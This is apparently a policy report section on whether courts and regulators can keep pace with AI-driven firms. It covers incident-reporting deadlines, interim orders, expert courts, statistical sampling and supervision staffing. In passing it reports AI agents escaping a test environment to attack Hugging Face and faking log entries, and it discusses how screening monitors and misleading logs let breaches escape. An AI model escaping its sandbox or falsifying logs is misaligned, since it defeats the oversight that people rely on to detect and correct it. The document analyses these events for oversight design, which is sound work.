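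The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and some sold for a cent. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The SEC and the futures regulator took 147 days to publish their full account of those 28 minutes. They had to combine records from many exchanges and firms, which used different formats and clocks. Their report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders that day and cancelled them before anyone could trade against them. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with helping to cause the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. How much he contributed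 to the crash is still disputed.

Five weeks after the crash, before it had a full explanation, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. These stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A more refined system later replaced them. Separate circuit breakers for the whole market, also revised after the crash, stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020.

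The SEC also ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders and trades across American markets. This took far longer. The SEC proposed the rule in May 2010 and adopted it in 2012, but firms did not begin reporting share trades until June 2020. The exchanges had planned for about 58 billion records a day, but the system came to receive several hundred billion. Its annual cost reached roughly $250 million, about five times the original estimate.

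The SEC let the exchanges pass their full share of the cost on to brokers. In July 2025, a federal appeals court in Atlanta overturned that arrangement because the SEC had not justified dropping its earlier plan to share the cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. As with the EU's platform fee, the regulator had a good reason to collect the money but had not followed the right steps.

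A similar trail for AI agents would need common formats and clocks from the start, since converting old logs is slow and expensive. The records would also have to be stored where the agents can't alter them. An overseer could start by requiring records of only the most dangerous tests, and add ordinary office work later if the cost allows.

### Interim measures: the WhatsApp cases

An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority issues before it decides a case. The Commission and Italy's competition authority both used one after Meta announced on 15 October 2025 that it would ban rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The ban would have left Meta's own assistant as the only one available on the service.

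| | Italy | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a procedure on the ban | 25 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 |
| Sent formal objections | None reported | February and April 2026 |
| Issued the order | 22 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 |
| Days from opening to order | 27 | 187 |

The Italian authority had a head start because it had been investigating Meta's AI assistant since July. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) explains that the authority broadened that case to cover the new terms, heard Meta and ordered the company to suspend them in Italy. Digital Policy Alert dates the order to 22 December, two days before the announcement. Meta's ban would not have taken full effect until 15 January, so the order came in time to prevent most of the harm.

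The Commission's order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) shows that Meta caused part of the delay in March, when it readmitted rival assistants but charged them a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. The Commission had to send new objections in April and held a hearing on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). An order that named only the October policy would not have covered the March fee. An AI-run firm could change its conduct much more often than Meta did, so an order should describe the result it requires.

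Meta had five working days to restore free access or face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports Meta's complaint that the order gave OpenAI and other large companies a free service subsidised by the European businesses that pay for it. Meta appealed in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May.

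The Commission can now issue interim measures against AI model providers too, including measures that keep a model off the market, and can do so before it opens proceedings. It needs initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. On paper, this test is easier to meet than the one in competition law, which requires the harm to be irreparable as well as serious.

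The power has two weaknesses. First, an order about an internal test would raise the same dispute over the research exemption, because the Commission would need evidence that the company had broken the Act. Second, the power comes from the Commission's own procedural rules. The original AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention it, so a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that only the legislature could grant. The platform fee case suggests that EU courts take such arguments seriously.

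### Halts, deadlines and approval

Even the Italian order took almost four weeks, so an overseer can't rely on orders to stop an attack that lasts four days. The overseer has to write the rule beforehand and have the firm's own systems apply it.

Circuit breakers work well because an exchange sees every price and can set an exact trigger. A developer could likewise pause an entire test whenever an agent reached a computer outside its assigned environment, and restart it only after a person had investigated. That rule would have stopped OpenAI's test on 26 May, six weeks before the attack, if the company's monitoring had detected the breach. The trigger has to be narrow, because Anthropic's software blocks more than 21,000 actions a month and pausing everything each time would make its agents useless.

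The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. California allows 15 days for critical safety incidents and New York, from January, allows 72 hours. Each period starts when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it. If each rule had covered the Hugging Face attack and the periods had started on 20 July, OpenAI's reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI announced the attack publicly on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made any difference. They are more useful against a company that would rather stay silent. Requiring companies to report near misses would help more, since that would have covered the agents' first access to the internet in May.

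Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of delay to the company. Under EU merger control, for example, companies above certain sizes may not complete a merger until the Commission approves it, which gives them a strong reason to supply what it asks for. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review and normally another 90 for an in-depth one, and if it misses the deadline, the merger can go ahead. At the 33 staff-weeks per model estimated earlier for the AI Office, a 25-working-day review would occupy about seven officials full-time. If the office missed its deadline for a model that could cause a catastrophe, a better default would be to allow release to a limited number of customers, because automatic approval would be reckless and automatic refusal would let an understaffed office block the whole market.

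*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* states that advanced models must be evaluated before they enter the EU market. Developers currently do this evaluation themselves, although the EU wants extra testing capacity of its own by 2027. Approval before release would also have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To cover such models, a regulator would have to approve the most dangerous internal tests, such as hacking tests with a model's safeguards switched off. It could do this quickly by checking that the test environment is isolated, without assessing the whole model.

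A sunset clause ends a rule or order on a fixed date unless the authority renews it, which makes it easier to act on incomplete evidence. The SEC first approved its circuit breakers for individual shares as a trial until December 2010, then extended and improved them. The Commission's WhatsApp order will expire by June 2029 even if the investigation is still open, but three years is a long time for a temporary order in a market that changes so quickly.

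### When speed produces wrong orders

A fast order is more likely to be wrong, so an overseer has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a mistake. If p is the probability that the company is breaking the law, H the harm that an order would prevent and C the cost of an unjustified order, the order is worth issuing when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose an order to pause a hacking test for a week would prevent €10 million of harm if the test is unsafe, and would cost €2 million if it is safe. The overseer should act if it thinks the chance that the test is unsafe is above 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. If the order instead took a popular model off the market at a cost of €50 million a week, the threshold would be 50 ÷ 60, or about 83%. Short, narrow orders therefore need less evidence, so pausing the one test is usually a better first step than taking the model off the market.

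Automatic rules can also go wrong. On the morning of 24 August 2015, circuit breakers for individual securities halted trading almost 1,300 times. Most of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. The halts made it harder to match the funds' prices to the value of the shares they held, which probably prolonged the disorder they were meant to limit. Halting many AI agents at once could cause similar trouble if hospitals or payment companies depended on them, so those organisations would need a tested way to continue without them.

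During the financial crisis in September 2008, the SEC banned investors from betting against the shares of 799 financial companies. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that trading in the larger companies' shares became much more expensive during the ban. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, later said that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits. The mistake was short because American law limits such emergency orders to 30 days, and this one ended after less than three weeks.

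The Commission had no such limit to protect it from a mistake in 2001, when it used interim measures to order IMS Health, which sells data on drug sales, to let competitors license its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. The EU court suspended the order within months because the legal basis was seriously open to doubt and the harm was not irreparable, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. The Commission eventually withdrew the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this defeat helps explain why the Commission did not use interim measures again until 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing contracts that favoured its own products.

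## Deciding technically complex AI disputes in court

A company can ask a court to overturn almost any order an overseer issues, and an authority that cannot issue its own orders has to ask a court for one. California asked for one on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the San Francisco Superior Court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers unlawful.

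Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he calls it one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That might show that the problem is hard to prevent, but it also makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

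If the case goes to trial, the court will have to establish what the agents did and what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The agents' faked log entries and the shutdown of OpenAI's research model will make that harder. Each side will probably hire experts, and a judge's experience in spotting dishonest witnesses helps little when two honest engineers disagree about what a transcript means. If California wins, the judge must turn "safer testing" into an order precise enough to enforce, and find a way to check that OpenAI still obeys it after replacing its models.

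### Do judges do worse in complex cases?

Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges*, studied 714 American competition-law decisions from 1996 to 2006. They classed a decision as complex if it contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economist". They also recorded which judges had already taken a basic economics course at George Mason University. They measured a decision's quality mainly by whether either side appealed, because the parties' economists are well placed to spot a judge's mistakes.

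| Decisions | Number | Appealed | Reversed, as a share of those appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 222 | 50.5% | 27.7% |
| Simple | 492 | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| By judges with the training | 97 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| By judges without it | 617 | 35.5% | 23.7% |

About 14% of complex decisions ended in a reversal, compared with 5% of simple ones (multiplying the last two columns gives these figures). But the raw gap exaggerates the effect of complexity. The sample includes 73 decisions by the FTC's in-house judges, most of them complex, and the parties appealed 92% of those. After Baye and Wright accounted for the type of case, the plaintiff, the court and the year, the gap in appeals between complex and simple decisions shrank from 24 percentage points to about 11.

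Training was associated with an appeal rate about 11 percentage points lower in simple cases, though the evidence was statistically weak. It made no detectable difference in complex cases. A judge's experience with competition cases made no clear difference either, but most of the judges had little or none, so the study is weak evidence of how well a specialist could do.

These are correlations, and an appeal is not proof of a mistake. Companies spend more on both economists and appeals when more money is at stake, so high stakes could explain part of the gap. Judges also chose whether to take the course, and those who did may already have been more careful. The study gives good reason to expect that technically complex rulings will take longer to become final, but it cannot show how often judges get the technical questions wrong.

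A later study, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022), compared federal judges' decisions before and after they attended the George Mason programme. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and imposed longer prison sentences. Training can therefore change judges' decisions as well as improve their understanding of a case, so AI laboratories should not pay for or design courses on AI for judges.

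### Experts, masters and specialist courts

American federal judges can appoint their own expert, but they rarely do. None did so in the 714 decisions Baye and Wright studied. Only about a fifth of the judges in a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993 had ever appointed one. Many were reluctant to interfere with a system in which each side presents its own case.

A neutral expert is most useful when many cases depend on the same question. In 1996, a judge handling thousands of claims over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether the implants caused disease. They reported two years later that the evidence did not establish a link. A similar panel could advise every court with a case about escaped AI agents, though it would be hard to find members with no ties to an AI laboratory.

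A judge can also appoint a special master to handle part of a case, such as disputes over documents, but can't hand over the case itself. In 1997, the judge in an early case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig to examine the technical and legal issues. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year, partly because it gave Lessig questions that a judge should decide.

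Some countries appoint experts to decide cases. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three that can include economists, and Germany's Federal Patent Court has engineers and scientists as judges. This suits AI disputes better than giving generalist judges a short course. But a specialist AI court would hear cases involving the same few companies year after year, which would expose it to some of the pressures that lead to regulatory capture.

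Reference manuals cost little and reach every judge, but they are open to political pressure. The fourth edition of the American judiciary's manual on scientific evidence added a chapter on AI at the end of 2025. Within weeks, the Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter on climate science from its version after Republican attorneys general complained of bias. Canada's judges have newer guidance on faked recordings. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), that guidance also warns that a party may dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

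### Google: five years to a remedy

The US government's case against Google's search monopoly shows how long a court can take and how much technical help it can arrange. Most of the dates come from the *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | The Justice Department and a group of states sue Google |
| 5 August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained its monopolies |
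| 2 September 2025 | Mehta rules on the remedy |
| 5 December 2025 | The court issues its final judgment |
| 9 December 2026 | Earliest date that both sides requested for arguments on appeal |

*United States v. Google* took almost four years to reach a ruling on liability and more than five to reach a final judgment. By then, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had heard hundreds of hours of testimony. Generative AI was almost absent from the market when the case began, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, but Judge Mehta adapted the remedy to it. For example, Google may not require phone manufacturers to install its AI assistant as a condition of getting its app store. A slow court can still issue an up-to-date order if the judge takes new evidence before deciding on the remedy.

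The remedy lasts six years, and Google must share some of its search data with qualified rivals. Mehta ordered the creation of a technical committee to help supervise this. According to PYMNTS, its members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and behavioural science, and they can see Google's source code and algorithms in confidence. Courthouse News reports that the fourth and fifth members were Bergemann, a Yale economist who studies online markets, and Saretto, the technology chief of a legal services company.

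The committee mainly advises. It helps the government and the states decide how to protect users' privacy before Google releases any data, and helps draft the licences that rivals must sign. It also receives audits of how much rivals rely on Google's search results. Mehta makes the final decision on disputed questions, which avoids the mistake in Lessig's appointment.

Eight months after the judgment, the parties were still settling the terms on which the committee's staff would work. The Justice Department and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) addresses whether courts could make staff testify and whether Google would pay their legal costs. Members and staff may not work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave unless the court approves. The parties' proposed list of competitors includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is a strict cooling-off rule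 for AI engineers, and a court that wants to recruit them should expect to pay them for accepting it.

An earlier committee suggests that this kind of supervision can last. A 2002 judgment in Microsoft's second competition case created a three-member technical committee. The judgment was due to expire after five years, but the court extended it until 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to produce usable technical documents for its rivals. Without engineers to test those documents, the court might have had to rely on Microsoft's assurance that they were complete.

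Google's committee could end early. The government has asked the appeals court for a tougher remedy, while Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly ruling altogether (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google has also told Mehta that the enforcers' proposals for applying the remedy go beyond his order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). A breakup would need less supervision afterwards, but American enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*).

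### Twenty million conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, the *Times* and other news organisations asked for 120 million user conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million, and they accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. A magistrate judge ordered it to supply all 20 million with personal details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026, two years into the case.

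At one minute per conversation, one person would need about 167 years of full-time work to read the sample, so both sides have to use software. The judge's task was to decide how much data the software needed. If 0.01% of conversations are relevant, the sample contains about 2,000 of them. The margin of error on their frequency, at 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96 ÷ √(number of relevant conversations)

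or about 4% of the estimate. A sample of 120 million would reduce this to about 2%, which hardly seems worth the extra threat to users' privacy. But if the case depended on how the frequency changed month by month over two years, each month would have only 83 relevant conversations in the smaller sample, and the margin would be about 22%. The larger sample would bring that down to 9%. A neutral statistician could explain this to a judge in an afternoon.

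The order also prevented OpenAI from choosing the search terms. Whenever a company offers to search its own records, an overseer risks letting the company choose the terms.

### AI output as evidence

An overseer that uses AI to sort records may want to show the results to a court. Suppose a model reads 100,000 transcripts, 50 of which show a serious breach, and flags all 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, that adds about 500 false alarms, so only about 9% of the flagged transcripts show a real breach. A judge who heard only that the model was "99.5% accurate" could easily be misled.

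Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American judges already require expert witnesses to use reliable methods. The rule clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover a party that presents AI output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would cover that case.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Because the comments were mixed, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not send it forward (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the AI produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low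 error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

The rule remains a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts for October, and by early November officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve, because only 15 judges in a recent survey said they had dealt with them. Ontario is moving faster, and the text of its rules on both subjects was due in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

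Rule 707 would not apply to California's suit, because state courts have their own rules of evidence. An overseer should still prepare as if the rule applied. The overseer can have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, record the error rates, and keep the exact model and instructions so the other side can repeat the test.

### Two rulings that give courts more to decide

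For 40 years, American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, although they can still consider the agency's view.

If Congress required safeguards against "catastrophic risk" without defining the term, a judge would make the final decision about what it meant, and two courts might disagree for years. Congress can avoid much of this by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term. The ruling also left in place the rules under which courts give weight to an agency's factual findings, so a regulator with good test results still has an advantage in disputes over what a model did.

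The SEC fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury in a federal court. The ruling could also apply to other agencies' fines if the offence resembles a traditional legal claim such as fraud. It is uncertain whether it would apply to the FRONTIER Act's daily fines on developers. The right to a jury in civil cases does not bind the states, so *Jarkesy* does not stop New York from fining developers itself.

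Companies had reason to distrust agencies' in-house courts. Baye and Wright cite a review of 16 FTC cases from 1983 to 2008, in which the commissioners upheld all 12 rulings against companies and overturned all four in companies' favour. A jury is more independent, but twelve people with no technical training may have to understand how an AI agent escaped from a test. Trials also take up lawyers' time, so a small agency would probably bring fewer cases or settle more of them.

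### Will cheap lawsuits swamp the courts?

Courts are receiving more documents written with AI, some of which cite cases that do not exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions dealing with these invented cases had passed 1,000 entries by spring 2026. It includes only mistakes that courts noticed, so it doesn't measure what share of filings contain them. Misuse of AI was among the main topics when leaders of the federal judiciary met in September, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

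Writing a false claim now takes far less work than checking it. A chatbot can produce a brief with 30 citations in a minute. If a clerk needs five minutes to check each citation, checking them all takes two and a half hours. Software can quickly establish whether a case exists, but somebody has to read it to see whether it supports the argument. Courts that use AI to keep up can make mistakes of their own. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings that their staff had drafted with AI.

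Cheaper legal help also lets people bring good claims that they would once have abandoned. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Even before chatbots, at least one side had no lawyer in about a quarter of federal civil cases.

Suppose someone has a 40% chance of winning $5,000 from an insurer whose AI agents wrongly rejected a claim. The case is worth $2,000 on average, so it isn't worth paying a lawyer $3,000, but it is worth paying $50 for AI help and a $405 court fee. Someone with a 2% chance of winning the same sum has a case worth $100. They would gain on average by filing if they only had to pay for the AI help, but the court fee deters them. Fees can therefore filter out weak claims without blocking most good ones, as long as courts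 waive them for people who cannot pay.

A rise in filings is a poor measure of harm. The surge in complaints to the Irish data protection authority, for example, could include many from people who would previously have put up with a breach. A court can learn more by tracking how many new claims succeed and how long each takes to decide.

The insurer can use AI too. If 20,000 customers sue, its AI agents can contest every claim at little cost, while the court still has to decide them one by one. Courts should group such cases, hear a representative sample and apply the findings to the rest where the law allows. The insurer would then have to explain its system properly in the grouped case, and the court could afford to appoint an expert for it.

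## Testing whether oversight scales with AI-driven operations

Suppose an insurer's AI agents settle ten times as many claims next year, while the courts and regulators that oversee the insurer keep roughly the same staff. Their oversight scales if they do not become less able to detect and stop wrongdoing as the insurer's AI-driven activity grows.

A simple test starts with coverage, the share of a firm's relevant conduct that an overseer can review in a given period:

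coverage = reviews ÷ acts that need review

To test whether oversight scales, an assessor can count the acts the firm took in the past year and the acts its overseer reviewed. The assessor then multiplies the firm's acts by ten and adds only the staff and tools that the overseer can realistically expect to get. If the share of acts reviewed falls, the assessor should find out whether the overseer could still catch the breaches that matter. The definition of an act should stay fixed throughout, because a firm could halve the count by treating two agent decisions as one.

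### Coverage and the size of fines

An overseer that reviews 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 acts covers 10% of them. If the firm's activity grows tenfold and the overseer's staff grows by 26%, the overseer can review 1,260 of 100,000 acts, and coverage falls to about 1.3%. The 26% is the increase that the 38 extra posts reported in Fortune would give the AI Office's staff of 145.

The 26% figure is pessimistic because it counts the whole office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the compliance and safety units, with about 40 more posts to come. That 56% increase would leave coverage at only 1.6%. Voss's target of 200 people, which Transformer applies to those two units, would bring it to 2.8%.

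Lower coverage weakens deterrence unless fines rise to compensate. If a breach is worth €1 million to the firm and the overseer catches one breach in ten, the fine has to be at least €10 million, since 10% of €10 million is €1 million. At 1.26% coverage, the fine has to be about €79 million. Both figures assume that every review finds the breach and every fine survives an appeal. If reviewers find 80% of the breaches in the operations they review and 60% of fines survive, the fine at 1.26% coverage has to be about €165 million.

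The economist Gary Becker's model of law enforcement suggests that a state could accept this trade and save money on inspectors by raising penalties. But the AI Act's 3% cap allows a €79 million fine only if a provider's turnover exceeds about €2.6 billion. For a provider small enough to face the €15 million maximum instead, coverage below 6.7% cannot deter a breach worth €1 million. Higher fines may also be a poor substitute for detection. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) remarks that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the probability of conviction affects offending more than a change in the punishment.

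Overseers have better odds of catching a breach when agents repeat it. If copies of one model break a rule in 100 separate acts, an overseer with 1.26% coverage has a 72% chance of reviewing at least one of them. If it does, it can search the firm's records for the other 99 and set a fine that reflects all 100.

### What a random sample can find

Statisticians have a good reply to anyone alarmed by falling coverage. The precision of a random sample depends on its size, and hardly at all on the share of the whole that it represents. If a fraction q of acts are faulty and the overseer reviews n of them at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

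1.96 × √(q(1 − q) ÷ n)

The formula does not include the total number of acts, which matters only when the sample is a large part of that total. If the insurer's agents wrongly reject 5% of claims, a sample of 1,000 out of 10,000 measures that rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. A sample of 1,260 out of 100,000 measures it to within about 1.2 points, which is slightly more precise even though the overseer checks only 1.26% of claims instead of 10%.

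An overseer can therefore keep measuring common faults however large the firm becomes, as long as the firm supplies complete records and cannot predict which records the overseer will check. Rare faults are much harder to measure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) tells surgeons that after n operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 1%.

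By the same rule, an overseer must review about three million acts to have a 95% chance of seeing a breach that occurs once in a million. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 125 years of full-time work. A breach at that rate would have occurred about 1,000 times among the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August 2026.

Screening software can reduce the number of reviews needed. If it flags 1% of all acts and those include 90% of the breaches, the overseer needs only about 33,000 reviews of flagged acts. But the overseer also has to verify the 90% figure. Breaches would make up only about one in ten million unflagged acts, so finding even one by random sampling would take some 30 million reviews. Planting known breaches in the records and counting how many the software flags takes much less work, but it only tests for breaches that somebody has thought of.

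### Why it matters who chooses the inspections

Pollution inspectors in Gujarat face the same choice between looking at random and looking where they expect trouble. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the regulator doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before. From that result alone, a budget holder might conclude that inspections don't work.

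The more likely explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year, but might inspect a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The regulator mostly reserved its serious penalties for extreme violators, so the owner of a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from a visit.

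Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator chose its targets and used the experiment to estimate it. In their simulations, inspections that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The officials made these choices with poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have made them even more effective.

An AI overseer could get a similar gain from good tips. According to Politis, the AI Office has channels for complaints from the public and for companies that build on a provider's model, in addition to its confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. Only the confidential channel is likely to produce tips about agents that a developer uses internally.

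Discretion also lets an official go easy on a favoured company, as some patent examiners did with firms that might later hire them. Choosing a share of inspections at random guards against that and can reveal problems nobody suspected. The overseer in the example might pick 1,000 of its 1,260 reviews itself and draw the other 260 at random. It could then estimate a 5% fault rate to within about 2.6 points from the random reviews alone.

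### How much more supervision does a bigger firm need?

Banking offers the best evidence on this question because American supervisors record the hours they spend on each bank. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses the Federal Reserve's records for about 770 bank holding companies between 1998 and 2014. The average company received about 1,500 hours a year, the equivalent of roughly three full-time supervisors for every four companies.

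Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so a simple comparison could make supervision look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore used differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, each Federal Reserve district has its own supervisors, and a bank received less attention when others in its district needed more. They estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress (failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks that already had those ratings, the reduction was 8 percentage points.

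Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared the largest banks in each district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that were not the largest in their district. Banks that received 20% more supervisory hours had earnings that were 9 to 10% less volatile.

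Larger banks were also cheaper to supervise for their size. Eisenbach and colleagues estimated that the hours needed to achieve a given level of safety grow in proportion to

(bank's assets)⁰·⁶

so a bank 10% larger needs only 6% more hours. In practice, hours rose about one-for-one with size, because supervisors worried much more about the failure of a large bank.

If the same exponent applied to AI-run firms, a tenfold increase in activity would require about four times as many hours, since 10⁰·⁶ ≈ 4. An overseer with 26% more staff would have less than a third of the hours it needed. The exponent could be lower for a firm whose agents are all copies of one model, because a fault found in one is probably present in all of them. It could be higher if the firm uses its growth to move agents into new kinds of work. The bank estimate also mostly compares institutions of different sizes, so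 it is a weak guide to one firm that grows tenfold in a year.

Overseers tend to add staff too late. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The study estimates that bank distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10% lower if the Fed had entered the crisis with as many supervisory staff as it had in 2014.

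Eisenbach (2016) explains that when supervisors ran short of time, they spent less of it on small banks and as much as before on large ones. The longer-term shift towards large banks after 2008 made those banks safer but increased risk at small banks by more, so the average bank became riskier. The shift may still have been sensible, since the failure of a large bank can damage the whole economy. The AI Office would face the same trade-off if it concentrated on the few most capable developers.

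### What AI does for the overseer

Overseers can use AI too, which makes some tasks much cheaper. At about five cents each, the price used earlier for Anthropic's flagged transcripts, a model could read three million transcripts for $150,000. Overseers could then afford to look for rare breaches by random sampling, provided the model can recognise them.

The work that people still do limits the gain. In a review that takes ten hours, AI might do nine hours' worth of reading, translating and cross-checking almost instantly. One official could then finish ten reviews in the time one used to take, but a faster AI could not raise that number further, because each review would still need an hour of human work. To keep coverage at 10% in the earlier example, each official would have to finish about eight times as many reviews, which leaves about 75 minutes of human work per review. If activity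 grew tenfold again and staff did not, each review would get less than eight minutes.

Some of the remaining work is hard to automate. An official has to decide whether a refusal was unlawful or merely harsh, judge whether an engineer is hiding something, and defend the decision in court. People also have to deal with the software's mistakes. The "99.5% accurate" model described earlier flags about 550 of every 100,000 transcripts, most of them wrongly. Checking 550 transcripts a week would occupy slightly more than one full-time reader. If the number of transcripts screened grew tenfold, the overseer would need 11 or 12 readers, even with equally accurate software.

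Officials, like courts, can save time by grouping similar cases. If one faulty instruction leads the insurer's agents to deny thousands of customers' claims, an official can decide once whether the instruction was lawful. The workload then grows with the number of different problems, which usually rises more slowly than the number of acts. A firm that gives each agent slightly different instructions would make grouping harder, so the overseer should require it to record which instruction each agent followed.

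Before relying on a model, an overseer should test it on breaches the overseer knows about. By the rule of three, a model that catches all 300 planted breaches probably misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. The overseer has to repeat this test whenever it changes the model.

The best models for oversight usually come from the companies that overseers most need to check. METR, for example, had to use an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI. A developer can also raise its prices or withdraw access. Using two models from different developers reduces the risk of shared blind spots. If each model misses 10% of breaches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of breaches get past both. If the models are closely related, nearly the full 10% might. At least one should be an open-weight model, so that the overseer can keep working if the developers refuse to help.

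### When overseers cannot follow the system

More reading capacity does not help if neither the officials nor their software can understand what they read. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank, for instance, because it can still judge the bank's performance and take the power back. That control becomes doubtful if the agent understands its principal far better than the principal understands the agent.

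Rost tests this on a hypothetical superintelligent AI with authority over a limited area of government. The AI fails four of six requirements. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, which concern limits on the scope of the AI's authority and whether institutions can withstand stress. The other two have no known institutional remedy: citizens could not follow the reasons for the AI's decisions and would lack effective control over an authority permanently more capable than they are.

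The conclusion applies to an AI-run firm only by analogy, because such a firm does not govern anybody in this sense. The most useful observation for an overseer is that separate safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same ability to understand the system. If an auditor, a regulator and a court each catch 70% of breaches and their mistakes are independent, 2.7% of breaches escape all three. But if all three depend on the same agent logs, and those logs are misleading in 20% of cases and nobody can tell, about 22% of breaches escape.

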